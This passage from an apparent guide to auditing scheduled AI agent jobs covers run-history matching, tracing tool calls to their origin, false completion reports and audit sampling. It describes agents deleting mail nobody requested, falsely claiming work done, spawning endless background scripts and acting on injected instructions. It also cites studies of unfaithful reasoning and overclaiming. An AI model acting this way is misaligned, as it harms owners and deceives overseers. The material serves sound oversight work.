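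A second scheduler can cause gaps as well as extra runs. Hermes uses a file lock to keep two schedulers from working through the same jobs at once. Nous Research's *Cron Troubleshooting* warns that jobs may be late or skipped when two gateways (the background processes that run the schedules) are active. The auditor can see whether two gateways are active now from the list of running processes, but needs the system's logs to check a past date.

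### Finding the cause of an extra run

Restarts are a common source of duplicates. If OpenClaw restarts during a timed job that gives the agent a prompt, it records the interrupted run as a failure. It then makes one fresh attempt at the job if the job is still enabled and unchanged and hadn't begun to deliver its result. OpenClaw does not retry commands and scripts this way. A failed row marked as interrupted, followed by another run, suggests a retry, but the history doesn't show whether the job's effects also happened twice.

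When Hermes can't reach the model, it can retry automatically up to three times, so one occurrence can produce up to four attempts. For coverage, these attempts count as one occurrence, however many rows they leave.

Restoring a backup can also repeat work, because an old copy of the Hermes job file may make yesterday's 9:00 run due again. Hermes first checks the ledger and skips the occurrence if it finds a completed run with that exact due time. Failed and unknown runs don't count as completed, so the job can run again after either.

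Two installations don't share a ledger, so neither can detect the other's runs. If someone copied the mailbox job to a new laptop and left the old one running, each history would show one run a day, all on time. The auditor can see the duplicates only by combining the histories or finding two summaries in the chat. Two jobs with the same prompt on one installation also produce duplicates, but each has its own identifier and occurrences, so the auditor should match them separately and then report the overlap.

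Manual runs are harder to match to a schedule when they start close to a due time. In Hermes, a manual run before the due time is an extra run, but one requested after the job has become due counts as the scheduled run. In OpenClaw, a forced run leaves the scheduled occurrence pending. If the owner of a one-time job due at 9:00 presses "Run now" at 8:58 and the request waits in the queue until 9:01, the 9:00 occurrence is still pending even though the manual run started after 9:00. An auditor who checked only the start time could mistake the manual run for the scheduled one.

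A run labeled "manual" may have been started by an agent through a tool call during a conversation, rather than by a person. In Hermes, the agent can also add instructions that apply only to that run and aren't saved in the stored job. The auditor has to read the conversation to find out who wanted the run and what the agent received.

Some runs are not started by a cron schedule. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a repeating prompt that runs inside a conversation and waits until the conversation is idle. The prompt's runs match no cron job, and their timing depends partly on how busy the conversation was. A webhook can also start a Hermes job as soon as something happens elsewhere, and the auditor should match that run to the event that triggered it.

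### Jobs that nobody recognises

The timing of unexplained runs can help show what started them. If they are evenly spaced, the cause is probably a schedule. If they follow the arrival of emails or changes to a repository, an event trigger is more likely. The auditor can then check the list of triggers for one that fits.

An unexpected run often comes from a forgotten job. Someone may have set it up for a project that has since ended, or deleted the conversation where they created it and assumed that this deleted the job too. If so, the job's creation record should show a plausible date, a known account and a prompt related to work the owner remembers.

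A job an intruder planted can look much the same, because a scheduled job is a convenient way to keep access to a machine. Hermes jobs, for example, survive updates and reboots. According to OpenClaw, anyone who can define a job that runs commands on the host can make the Gateway start a process with the Gateway's privileges. That process can read the credentials available to the Gateway and change any configuration files it can write to.

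To tell the two apart, the auditor should compare several records:

- Creation: whether a conversation, a management request or a dated backup shows where the job came from.
- Account: whether the creator's account had an unusual login shortly before.
- Payload: whether the job reads credentials, downloads code or sends data to an unfamiliar address.
- Recipient: whether the results go to the owner, to a stranger or to nobody.

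None of these is conclusive alone. An intruder using the owner's account leaves a creation record in the owner's name, and an intruder who can edit the job file can probably enter a false date. A legitimate job may lack a record of the conversation that created it because that record has expired. A suspicious payload is stronger evidence than a missing creation record, and it is a reason to disable the job and preserve the files before investigating further.

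The creation record can also show that the agent created the job itself after reading hostile instructions in an email or on a web page. In that case the account and login are genuine, and auditors can look for the instructions in the transcript just before the creation call.

### A week with 168 occurrences and 168 rows

Suppose an hourly job is due 168 times from Monday 2 November to Sunday 8 November 2026. On Wednesday, the machine is off from 1:30 to 11:40, so the job misses its ten occurrences from 2:00 to 11:00. The scheduler makes one catch-up run at 11:41. The owner then starts nine manual runs, one every ten minutes from 12:05 to 13:25, to check that the job works again. All the other runs start on time.

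| Result | Occurrences | Rows in the history |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 158 | 158 |
| Catch-up | 1 | 1 |
| Missed | 9 | 0 |
| Manual | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 168 | 168 |

The totals agree exactly, yet nine occurrences never ran. Three measures describe the week better:

- On-time coverage: 158 ÷ 168 = 94.0%
- Coverage including the catch-up run: 159 ÷ 168 = 94.6%
- Manual share of runs: 9 ÷ 168 = 5.4%

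Coverage is measured against the number of occurrences, and the manual share against the number of runs. These two numbers happen to be equal here. Without the manual runs, the history would have 159 rows and coverage would be the same.

A window that is too long would hide the problem. If the manual runs had no label and the auditor used a 12-hour window, the algorithm could pair all nine with the missed occurrences, because even the last run started less than 12 hours after 2:00. Calculated coverage would then be 100%. With a 50-minute window, the nine runs stay unmatched, because the runs at 12:00 and 13:00 have already been paired with the only occurrences within the window.

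In Hermes, this history would have 169 rows, since the nine missed occurrences would share one row, `missed ×9`. These measures count the catch-up run as only one occurrence, even if it did the work of all ten, so the auditor should report the coverage figure alongside the job's purpose.

### Fitness and precision

Process mining, which studies how organisations work by analysing logs of what they did, uses closely related measures. One branch, conformance checking, compares a log with a process model, which describes the permitted sequences of steps. The two main measures are fitness and precision. *Precision and Fitness in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2021) defines fitness as the share of logged behaviour that the model allows, and precision as the share of allowed behaviour that appears in the log.

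If the schedule is the model and the run history is the log, fitness corresponds to the share of runs that match the schedule. In the example, 159 of 168 runs match, and the other 9 are manual. Precision corresponds to coverage, the share of scheduled occurrences that have a run. Both are 94.6%, again because the numbers of runs and occurrences happen to be equal.

The comparison with process mining is limited because a process model usually permits behaviour, whereas a schedule requires it. *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs* (2026) describes precision as a penalty for models that are too general, so low precision usually indicates a problem with the model. Low coverage in an audit instead indicates a problem with the scheduler or the machine it runs on.

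A schedule is also easier to judge because it gives a finite list of due times, and the auditor can check every one while the history survives. An event log, by contrast, contains only examples of a process and can't be expected to be complete, so precision is hard to measure reliably, as *Discovering Process Models With Long-Term Dependencies While Providing Guarantees* (2022) points out.

Researchers often combine fitness and precision by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Keeping the two scores separate is better for an audit, because missed runs and unexplained runs are different problems.

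### Alignments and where they fit agents badly

The standard method for conformance checking is the alignment. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, explain it as a search for the permitted sequence closest to what happened. A step that appears in both is a synchronous move. A step that appears only in the log is a log move, and a required step missing from the log is a model move. Log moves and model moves have a cost, and the best alignment is the cheapest one:

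fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost in the worst case)

In the worst case nothing matches, so every recorded step and every required step adds to the cost.

Suppose the mailbox job should list the messages, read them, write a summary and send it. On Monday the agent did all four and also deleted some messages after reading them. The alignment has four synchronous moves and one log move, for the deletion. If each mismatch costs 1, the worst case is 5 + 4 = 9, and fitness is 1 − 1/9, or 88.9%. That seems high for a run that destroyed mail. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, note that costs can vary with the activity, because some deviations matter much more than others. If a deletion costs 10, the worst case becomes 18 and fitness falls to 1 − 10/18, or 44.4%. Somebody therefore has to judge how harmful each deviation would be before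 the score is calculated.

The same method works for the schedule. The 168-run week has 159 synchronous moves, nine model moves and nine log moves, so its fitness is 1 − 18/336, or 94.6%. But the model must include time. A model that only required 168 runs in a row would match all 168 rows and give a perfect score, which is the same error as comparing totals. According to *Timed Alignments with Mixed Moves* (2022), earlier research on alignments had always used models without time.

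*Timed Alignments* (Chatain and Rino, 2022) extends alignment to timestamps by finding the smallest changes that would make a record fit a timed model. Of the formal methods, it is the closest to matching by least delay. The paper solves the problem for two ways of measuring the changes, and for one of them the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the record and the model. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that alignments can be very hard to compute in general, but schedules avoid this difficulty because they are simple lists.

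Alignments are better suited to schedules than to the work inside a run. In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) tested process mining on four agents that ran a simulated coffee shop. Eighteen practitioners placed orders and produced 371 records, some with induced failures. Conformance checking found real deviations, such as an order agent that did not calculate the total. But for similar orders, the agent that made the drinks estimated the preparation time in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4, and all the orders went through.

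Process mining traditionally treats such variation as something to reduce. Vu and colleagues argue that it is intrinsic to agents, which can legitimately take different routes to the same result. An alignment would penalize every route that the process model's designer hadn't foreseen. Often there is no process model to compare with, because the prompt is the only description of the process. Their method also assumes that each conversation is one case, which is wrong when a conversation changes topic or, as with OpenClaw's custom sessions, contains several runs.

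The method is more useful where a procedure is compulsory. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents on a benchmark resembling banks' customer identity checks. Between 31% and 49% of an agent's correct answers came from runs that used none of the prescribed verification tools. An audit that checked only the answers would have passed all of these runs. When a server released the instructions one step at a time, every model followed the procedure more closely.

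A few firm rules suit most scheduled agents better than a complete model. Rehse and colleagues describe rule-based checking, which can limit how often a step occurs or require one step to follow another. *AgentLTL* (2026) applies such rules to agents' tool calls, including their order and what they act on. In one of its examples, two runs had the same prompt and gave the same correct answer, but only one retrieved any evidence. For the mailbox job, a single rule against deletions would have caught Monday's run and still let the agent read the messages in any order.

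Such rules would still pass a summary that left out the most important message. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) explains that software can verify that a step took place and that its output has the right format, but not that the content is adequate.

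## Checking what each run did

In the mailbox case, Monday's run started on time, matched its scheduled occurrence and was recorded as a success, but it also deleted mail. Matching shows only that a run started when one was due, so the auditor still has to compare the agent's actions with the job's instructions and with the mailbox.

### From tool calls to effects

The check has five steps:

1. List every tool call in the run's transcript, with its arguments, time and result. Include the calls of any helper agents.
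2. Compare each call with the payload in force when the run began. Did the prompt ask for this action?
3. Compare it with the permissions in force. Did the settings allow it?
4. Look up the effect in the records of the service that the call reached.
5. Search those records for effects from the same period that have no tool call.

Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3 kept records that help with the first step. The result of a shell command could include its duration and its exit code, which shows whether the command reported an error. When someone deleted a session, OpenClaw only renamed the transcript file, so a missing transcript may still be on the disk. Separate log files recorded the start and end of each tool call. A call that is in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has altered the transcript, but OpenClaw keeps log files for only 24 hours, which leaves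 little time to check.

The arguments of a tool call matter as much as the tool's name. In one experiment in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who did not own the agent persuaded it to send him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. A list of tool names would show only an agent reading mail and sending a file, which is ordinary work, so an auditor would need to see the recipient to recognize the leak.

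The second and third steps can give different results. For example, the broad default access of a Claude cloud task may well allow a deletion that nobody requested. If the prompt included something the settings blocked, the auditor should expect unfinished work. An unrequested action that the settings should have blocked is the most serious finding, because it means a control failed.

A web request that starts a Claude cloud task can include its own text. Anthropic labels that text as untrusted data and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to. The auditor therefore needs both the saved prompt and the request text, because an instruction that appears only in the request counts as part of the job only if the saved prompt told Claude to act on it.

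### Monday's run, call by call

Suppose the mailbox held 60 messages on Monday, the prompt was "Summarise the mailbox", and the job's settings told the agent to post the result in the owner's chat. The comparison might look like this:

| Instruction | Tool calls and results | Effect in the service's records | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the mailbox | List messages: 60 found | None expected | Instructed |
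| Summarise the mailbox | Read 48 messages: no errors | 48 messages marked as read | Instructed, but 12 messages left out |
| None | Delete 40 messages: 38 succeeded, 2 timed out | 40 messages in the trash, deleted under the owner's name | Not instructed |
| Post the summary | Send one message: identifier returned | A summary that begins "I reviewed all 60 messages" | Delivered, with a false claim |

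From the transcript alone, an auditor would count 38 deletions. The trash contains 40 messages because the two calls that timed out had reached the mail service before the connection failed. If the trash contained 43, three deletions would not match any tool call, and the auditor would look for a filter rule or another device that could have deleted them.

The auditor should also compare the message identifiers in the second and third rows. The agent left 12 messages unread and deleted 40, so it may have deleted some that it had never opened. The owner would want to see those first, since the summary can't include them.

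### Tracing an action to its origin

To find out why the agent deleted the messages, the auditor starts at the first deletion call and reads backwards to find an entry that explains it. The signs below apply to the OpenClaw versions described by Gruber and Hilgert and in *Agents of Chaos*.

| Origin | Sign in the transcript | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A person's message | An entry labelled "user", which for Telegram includes the sender's name, account number and time | The chat service |
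| A timer | A session named after a job, or a system event in the main conversation | The run history |
| A heartbeat | A prompt to follow the heartbeat checklist | The checklist as it was at the time |
| A memory entry | A memory file that the agent read, or that the software added to its context | The earlier conversation in which the agent wrote the entry |
| A parent agent | An entry labelled "user" in the helper's transcript | The parent's call that started the helper |

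Memory entries are the easiest to miss, because the instruction may be weeks old. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, a request such as "remember this" added a line to a daily file, and the agent's standing instructions were to read the two most recent files at the start of each session. A separate file of long-term memories went into every prompt. If the owner had once complained about a cluttered inbox, the agent might have stored that complaint and acted on it on Monday, even though the job's own prompt didn't mention it.

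OpenClaw itself can also add a prompt. If an isolated run's first answer looks like just a progress update, such as "on it", OpenClaw asks the agent once more for the actual result. An auditor could mistake this second prompt for a message from a person.

The "user" label on a parent agent's orders can also mislead the auditor. To check whether the orders came from a parent agent, the auditor searches the other transcripts for a `sessions_spawn` call with the helper's session identifier. OpenClaw's list of helper runs is less reliable for this, because by default it dropped finished entries about an hour after they were created, while the helper's transcript often stayed on the disk.

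Agents can misread such labels too. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Flux saw its own Discord messages tagged with its user number and concluded that a second copy of itself was writing them. It then posted its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy.

When a Claude cloud task makes a commit or sends a Slack message through a connected account, the action carries the owner's name, so the name alone doesn't show whether the owner or Claude took it. For code, the branch name can help, because Claude pushes its work to a branch beginning with `claude/` unless the prompt names another. For other services, the auditor has to match the time and content of the action to a tool call. If no call matches, the owner may have taken the action.

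### The four classes

With the origin established, the auditor can classify the action. Gruber and Hilgert describe their four classes as points on a spectrum and don't give detailed tests, but the following are workable:

- **Directly instructed:** a person's words name the action.
- **Interpreted from an ambiguous instruction:** the words could cover the action, but a milder action would also have satisfied them.
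- **Initiated by the agent:** no instruction covers the action, and the records are complete enough to show this.
- **Indeterminate:** records are missing, or they support more than one of the other classes.

The third class needs the most evidence, because the auditor has to show that no instruction existed. If the transcripts survive but that week's memory files don't, Monday's deletions are indeterminate, even if they look like the agent's own idea, because the missing files could have contained an instruction.

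The auditor classifies each action in a run individually. On Monday, for example, the owner directly instructed the reading, but the deletions fall into a different class. The class doesn't show whether the person who gave an instruction had the right to give it, so the auditor should record that person's name and authority separately.

### When the agent's report contradicts the system

*Agents of Chaos* includes a case where both points matter. In the study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with email, Discord, permanent storage and unrestricted command-line access. Some used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The paper describes eleven cases of failure. It was meant to show that such failures can happen, so the cases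 don't indicate how often they do.

In the first case, a researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email and eventually offered to reset its whole email set-up, which the researcher approved twice. After the reset, Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. The reset had removed only the local set-up, which cut off Ash's own access to its mail.

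The reset was directly instructed by the tests above, although the researcher who approved it was not Ash's owner. The transcript alone would have shown a reset command that worked, and only the provider's mailbox showed that the report was false.

In another case, a researcher asked the agent Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went stale. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" When two agents were asked to reply to each other's messages, they conversed for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. One of them also created a scheduled job to keep checking for new messages. Token use was small, but neither the conversation nor the job had an end point.

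When a researcher asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, it checked for about three minutes and stopped, so not every request of this kind went wrong. But the failures suggest also comparing the machine's running processes and scheduled jobs before and after any run that can use the command line, because background scripts like Ash's wouldn't appear on the agent's job list.

### How often completion reports are false

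Several later studies measured how often agents misreport their work. Their figures differ widely, largely because they counted different things.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. They looked for episodes where a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done, and found that 22.6% of these episodes involved an inaccurate report of the agent's own work. The episodes became rarer over time, but the share with inaccurate reports grew. The method can't find a false report that nobody noticed.

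*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) has the same limitation, because it relies on users' own accounts of failures. It classifies 679 of these failures (10.3%) as agents misrepresenting what they had done. One user found that an agent had left unchanged one of the 15 files it said it had changed.

Sampling the reports themselves avoids this problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records of the work. In 162 of them (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

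Benchmarks have tested how accurately agents report on work that is long or that fails. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review tasks and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent. By that lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs they claimed a complete review, and in another 213 they didn't mention the missed files. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted how often simulated customer-service agents and agents using personal apps claimed success in runs that had failed.

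| Source | Counted among | Share with a false or misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| *Babysitting AI Agents* | Failures that users described | 10.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which developers objected | 22.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled reports from real coding sessions | 37.2% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All benchmark runs | 54.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Runs that missed at least one file | 80.4% |
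| Advani | Failed airline and retail runs | 45–48% |
| Advani | Failed telecom runs | 3% |
| Advani | Failed personal-app runs that stated an outcome | 75.8% |

Yang and colleagues' figure is the most relevant to an auditor who opens a random report, though it comes from coding sessions, not scheduled jobs. Smyth and colleagues' rates are probably too high for everyday work, because the researchers designed demanding tasks after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. But strong models have the problem too. Among incomplete runs, the misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

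The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks could check the result independently. Perhaps agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the outcome. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, since it rests on 15 false reports in one kind of task. If it is right, agents would be more likely to make false claims about scheduled jobs, because nobody is watching when they finish.

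Agents that make false reports have often done real work. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was meant to update hadn't changed. In another, an agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old one. The auditor should therefore confirm that an effect happened and that it reached the right place and the right version.

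Software can help find suspect reports. In Advani's personal-app runs, a strong sign of false success was a series of calls that only read data, followed by a claim of completion. An auditor can easily search for this pattern. If a job was supposed to change something and the transcript contains no call that could have changed it, the claim of completion is almost certainly false.

Asking another model to judge the whole run worked badly in Advani's tests. No judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and confident language tended to mislead them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83. Yang and colleagues got better results by telling a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to check each claim in a report against the records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model whether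 a report contained any unfaithful claims, it found only 60%, so much of the improvement came from the detailed instructions.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports an even better score, 96.5% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Its auditing agent searched a research system's records for errors that the researchers had inserted, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Even a good checker reads only the records it is given, so an auditor should use it to choose which claims to confirm with the service concerned.

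### Partial and repeated effects

A run that stops halfway may have made only some of its changes. When OpenClaw retries a run that a restart interrupted, it doesn't guarantee that the effects of the interrupted tool calls happen exactly once. It asks the agent to reconcile the earlier work before continuing, but the model may do this badly.

Suppose a job sends reminders to five customers and the machine crashes while sending the third. The transcript then has two calls with results and one without. The first two customers got their reminders, and the third may or may not have. If the retry checks the sent folder first, it can find which customers still need one. If it starts over from the first customer, the first two end up with two reminders each, and the third with one or two.

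A call without a result may therefore still have taken effect, so the auditor has to check the service's records to see whether it did, and how many times. For the reminders, that means counting the messages each customer received, because two calls in the transcripts could have produced one message or two.

Some actions are safe to repeat. Deleting a message by its identifier twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but repeating a call to delete the ten oldest messages removes another ten. The auditor can often tell from a call's arguments whether it is safe to repeat.

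OpenClaw doesn't retry some runs, including interrupted jobs that an event started and runs that somebody stopped by hand, and these can leave work half done. Stopping a run doesn't undo the changes it already made, so the owner should check what the first attempt did before starting the job again.

Background commands can also change things after the recorded end of a run. For isolated runs, OpenClaw names the unfinished commands in the run history. If the mailbox job had left a clean-up script running at 9:04, deletions at 9:20 could still have come from that script.

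### What the agent's reasoning shows

Transcripts often include text in which the model works through the task before acting, but this text may not show why the model acted as it did. For example, if Monday's transcript contains "the inbox is nearly full, so I'll delete the newsletters", the full inbox may still not be the reason the model deleted them.

The recorded reasoning may be incomplete. OpenClaw can store only what the model's provider sends, and Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini send summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative. But a summary may leave out the relevant sentence, so the absence of a reason is only weak evidence that the model didn't have one.

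Even a full transcript may not match how the model reached its decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems and compared when a model appeared to settle on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in its text. The two often differed, and in the most common mismatch the model went on reasoning after it had settled. Some of the reasons in a transcript may therefore come after the decision they seem to explain.

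*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes reasoning that omits important parts of a decision, so that a reader couldn't have predicted the action from it. It also cites earlier work in which models answered "Yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked the reverse, so at least one of the explanations they gave for the two answers must have been wrong.

Asking the agent afterwards is a worse way to check what it did. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a one-sentence instruction into the model's reasoning to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The models included the obvious choice more than 99% of the time without the instruction, but between 7% and 44% of the time with it, depending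 on the model and the wording.

The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models admitted to an openly hostile inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases, and to a more reasonable-sounding one in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they tended to give plausible but unrelated explanations. The inserted sentences were artificial, so the rates may differ for reasoning that a model writes itself. Still, the true cause was in the text from the time of the decision and was usually missing from the later explanation. An auditor should save the original transcript and give it much more weight than the agent's later explanation.

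Stated reasoning is most useful as a lead. The auditor can check the sentence about the full inbox by finding out whether the mail service returned a storage warning before the first deletion. If it did, the explanation is more credible. If the mailbox was nearly empty, the auditor should look for another cause, such as a memory entry. In both cases, the finding that the agent deleted 40 messages rests on the tool calls and the mail service's records.

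### Why a rerun can't prove what happened

An agent can act differently each time it runs the same prompt, so rerunning a job may not reproduce what happened in the original run. Smyth and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 do each of five tasks 20 times, with the same prompt and files every time it repeated a task. It opened every file in 39 of the 100 runs. Since 39 isn't a multiple of 20, there must have been at least one task where it opened every file in some runs but not in others.

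A few reruns without deletions are weak evidence that the agent didn't delete the mail. If it deletes messages in one run out of ten, five reruns will show no deletions 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A rerun that does delete messages shows that the agent can do so under today's conditions, but it doesn't prove that the agent did so on Monday, because the mailbox, the agent's memory and perhaps the model have changed since then.

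Reruns are better for testing a repair. If the owner adds "do not delete anything" to the prompt, twenty runs will give some idea of whether the agent follows the instruction. The runs should use a copy of the mailbox, because any run that reproduces the fault will delete mail.

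## How much to test and which records to keep

A program can match a week of hourly runs to their due times in seconds. Checking what a run did takes much longer, because an auditor has to compare its transcript with the prompt and with the records of every service it reached. At half an hour per run, the week's 168 runs would take 84 hours. Most auditors will therefore read only some of the transcripts, and they need to know what they can conclude about the rest.

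Financial auditors face the same choice. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, lets them test every item, select specific items or draw a sample. Under the standard, one reason to test everything is that automation can do the work effectively.

### What a program can check in every run

Besides matching times, software can do several checks on every run:

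- compare the configuration in force with the version the owner approved
- search the transcript for calls that delete, send, pay or change a schedule
- look up each message or file identifier in the service's own records
- flag runs that were unusually short, long or expensive

Other questions need human review because a program can't easily decide whether "keep the inbox tidy" covers a deletion, or whether a summary left out the most important message.

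The auditor has to follow up on whatever the program flags. In the Federal Register (2024), the PCAOB explained that auditors can sometimes group flagged items that have a common cause, such as invoices and payments that differ only because exchange rates moved. Similarly, one explanation is enough for nine occurrences missed during the same power cut, but if they were missed at scattered times, the auditor probably needs several.

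Even a perfect match between two records may not be enough if both came from the same source. In the Federal Register notice's example, an auditor matches the quantities a company invoiced with the quantities it shipped. Because the company produced both sets of figures, the auditor may still have to examine a sample of outside documents, such as customers' orders. A run history and a transcript from the same machine have the same weakness.

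### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor picks 25 runs at random, reads them in full and finds no faults. If a share p of all runs were faulty, the chance of picking 25 sound ones would be about (1 − p)²⁵. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For a sample of n runs, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs read, all without faults | 95% upper bound on the fault rate |
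|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest samples. A sample of 25 runs without a fault is therefore compatible with a fault in about one run in nine. If one of the 25 runs has a fault, this formula no longer applies, and the corresponding bound is 17.6%.

Sampling is much better at putting an upper bound on the fault rate than at finding a rare fault. If exactly one of the 168 runs is bad, a random sample of 25 has a 15% chance (25 ÷ 168) of including it. If five are bad, the chance of catching at least one is 56%. To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad run, the auditor would have to read 160 of the 168. A low fault rate gives a mailbox's owner little reassurance, because a single bad run can delete everything in it.

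The bound holds only if every run has the same chance of selection, so the auditor can't take just the newest 25 or only those with surviving transcripts. If a selected run's transcript has expired, the auditor should report that run as unresolved instead of replacing it. The auditor also has to decide what counts as a fault before starting to read, and must recognise every fault in the selected runs.

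The formula assumes an unlimited number of runs, which makes it slightly cautious for a single week. An exact calculation for 168 runs gives a limit of 17 faulty runs, or 10.1%. That limit covers only that week, and applying it to the next week assumes that the prompt, model, permissions and kind of material the agent handles stay much the same.

### Which runs to read in full

AS 1105 suggests choosing specific items that are suspicious, unusual or especially prone to risk, or that have a history of error. For a scheduled agent, that means the following runs:

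- Unscheduled and manual runs, because the schedule doesn't explain who wanted them.
- Late and catch-up runs, because the agent may have acted at a time the prompt wasn't written for.
- Runs that used high privileges, such as the power to delete, pay or publish, because one mistake can do lasting damage.
- The first run after any change to the prompt, model or permissions.

In the earlier week of 168 rows, nine runs were manual and one was a catch-up run. If the auditor has time to read 35 runs and one run that week was bad, a random sample would include it 20.8% of the time. Reading all ten special runs and a random 25 of the other 158 would always catch the bad run if it was among the ten, and would catch it 15.8% of the time otherwise. The second plan is better if the chance that the bad run is among the ten exceeds 6%, their share of the week's runs, so reading all ten is justified even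 if they are only slightly riskier than average.

The auditor has to report the two groups separately, because AS 1105 doesn't allow projecting results from hand-picked items to the whole population. If three of the ten special runs were faulty, that doesn't suggest a 30% fault rate for the week. If the 25 random runs were clean, the 11.3% bound applies only to the 158 ordinary runs.

When every run of a job has high privileges, the auditor can first have a program find the runs that used them. The mailbox job runs only five times a week, so its auditor can read every transcript.

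### Using a model as the reader

A model could read all 168 transcripts, so finding the bad run would no longer depend on which transcripts were sampled. With detailed instructions, GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the unfaithful claims in the coding reports that Yang and colleagues studied. If a model did equally well here, it would be far more likely to catch a single bad run than a person reading 25 transcripts.

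Relying on a model alone is risky because it may miss the same kind of fault every time, particularly if it is closely related to the agent's own model and misreads the prompt in the same way. The transcript of a mailbox job also contains text from strangers, which could include instructions aimed at any model that reads it.

False alarms matter too when faults are rare. If the model wrongly flags 5% of sound runs, it will raise about eight false alarms in a week with one bad run. This seems acceptable, since a person can check nine transcripts in an afternoon, but the auditor shouldn't report the flags as findings before checking them.

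Missed faults also weaken the sampling bound. If the reader recognises only 87% of faults, the bound for 25 clean runs rises from 11.3% to 13.0% (11.3 ÷ 0.87). At 60%, the same model's result with a simple question, it rises to 18.8%. The same correction applies to human readers, who also miss faults.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's advice to grade agent tests with fixed rules where possible, a model where necessary, and a person where the result needs further validation. In Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models, model judges score the transcripts and pass the most worrying ones to people.

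It would be sensible to have a person also read a random sample of the runs that the model did not flag. If the person reads 25 of them and finds no faults, the 11.3% bound applies to the unflagged runs. Any fault the person finds is evidence of what the model misses in this job.

### Testing the run history itself

This arithmetic depends on a complete list of runs. AS 1105 requires auditors who use company-produced information to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, and to check that the information is detailed enough for the purpose. A scheduler's run history counts as company-produced information because the system under audit generated it.

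PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) reports that in both 2021 and 2022, about 17% of comment forms, the initial notices of deficiencies that inspectors send to audit firms, involved insufficient testing of the data and reports auditors used. One problem was that auditors had picked items to test from a company's list without checking that the list was complete, so their samples couldn't include any items missing from it.

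An auditor needs to test a run history for accuracy and completeness in opposite directions. To test accuracy, the auditor takes rows from the history and looks for evidence elsewhere, such as a matching entry in the mail provider's log. To test completeness, the auditor starts from effects in outside services and looks for the matching rows, as when checking the list of jobs for gaps. Reading more rows can't replace this second test.

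PCAOB staff also remind auditors to find out how a report was generated. For a run history, the auditor should record the command or screen used, the filters, the row limit, the time zone and the time of the export. Running the export personally is better than accepting a spreadsheet from the owner.

AS 1105 generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source as more reliable than internal records, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained through others. So a log obtained directly from the mail provider is better evidence than a copy forwarded by the owner. If auditors use a forwarded copy, a new paragraph in the standard requires them to understand where it came from and to test either whether the company changed it or the controls over its handling. The amendments that added this paragraph apply to fiscal years beginning on or after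 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

The standard also warns that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. For example, a hundred summaries in which the agent reports success are still only the agent's account of its work.

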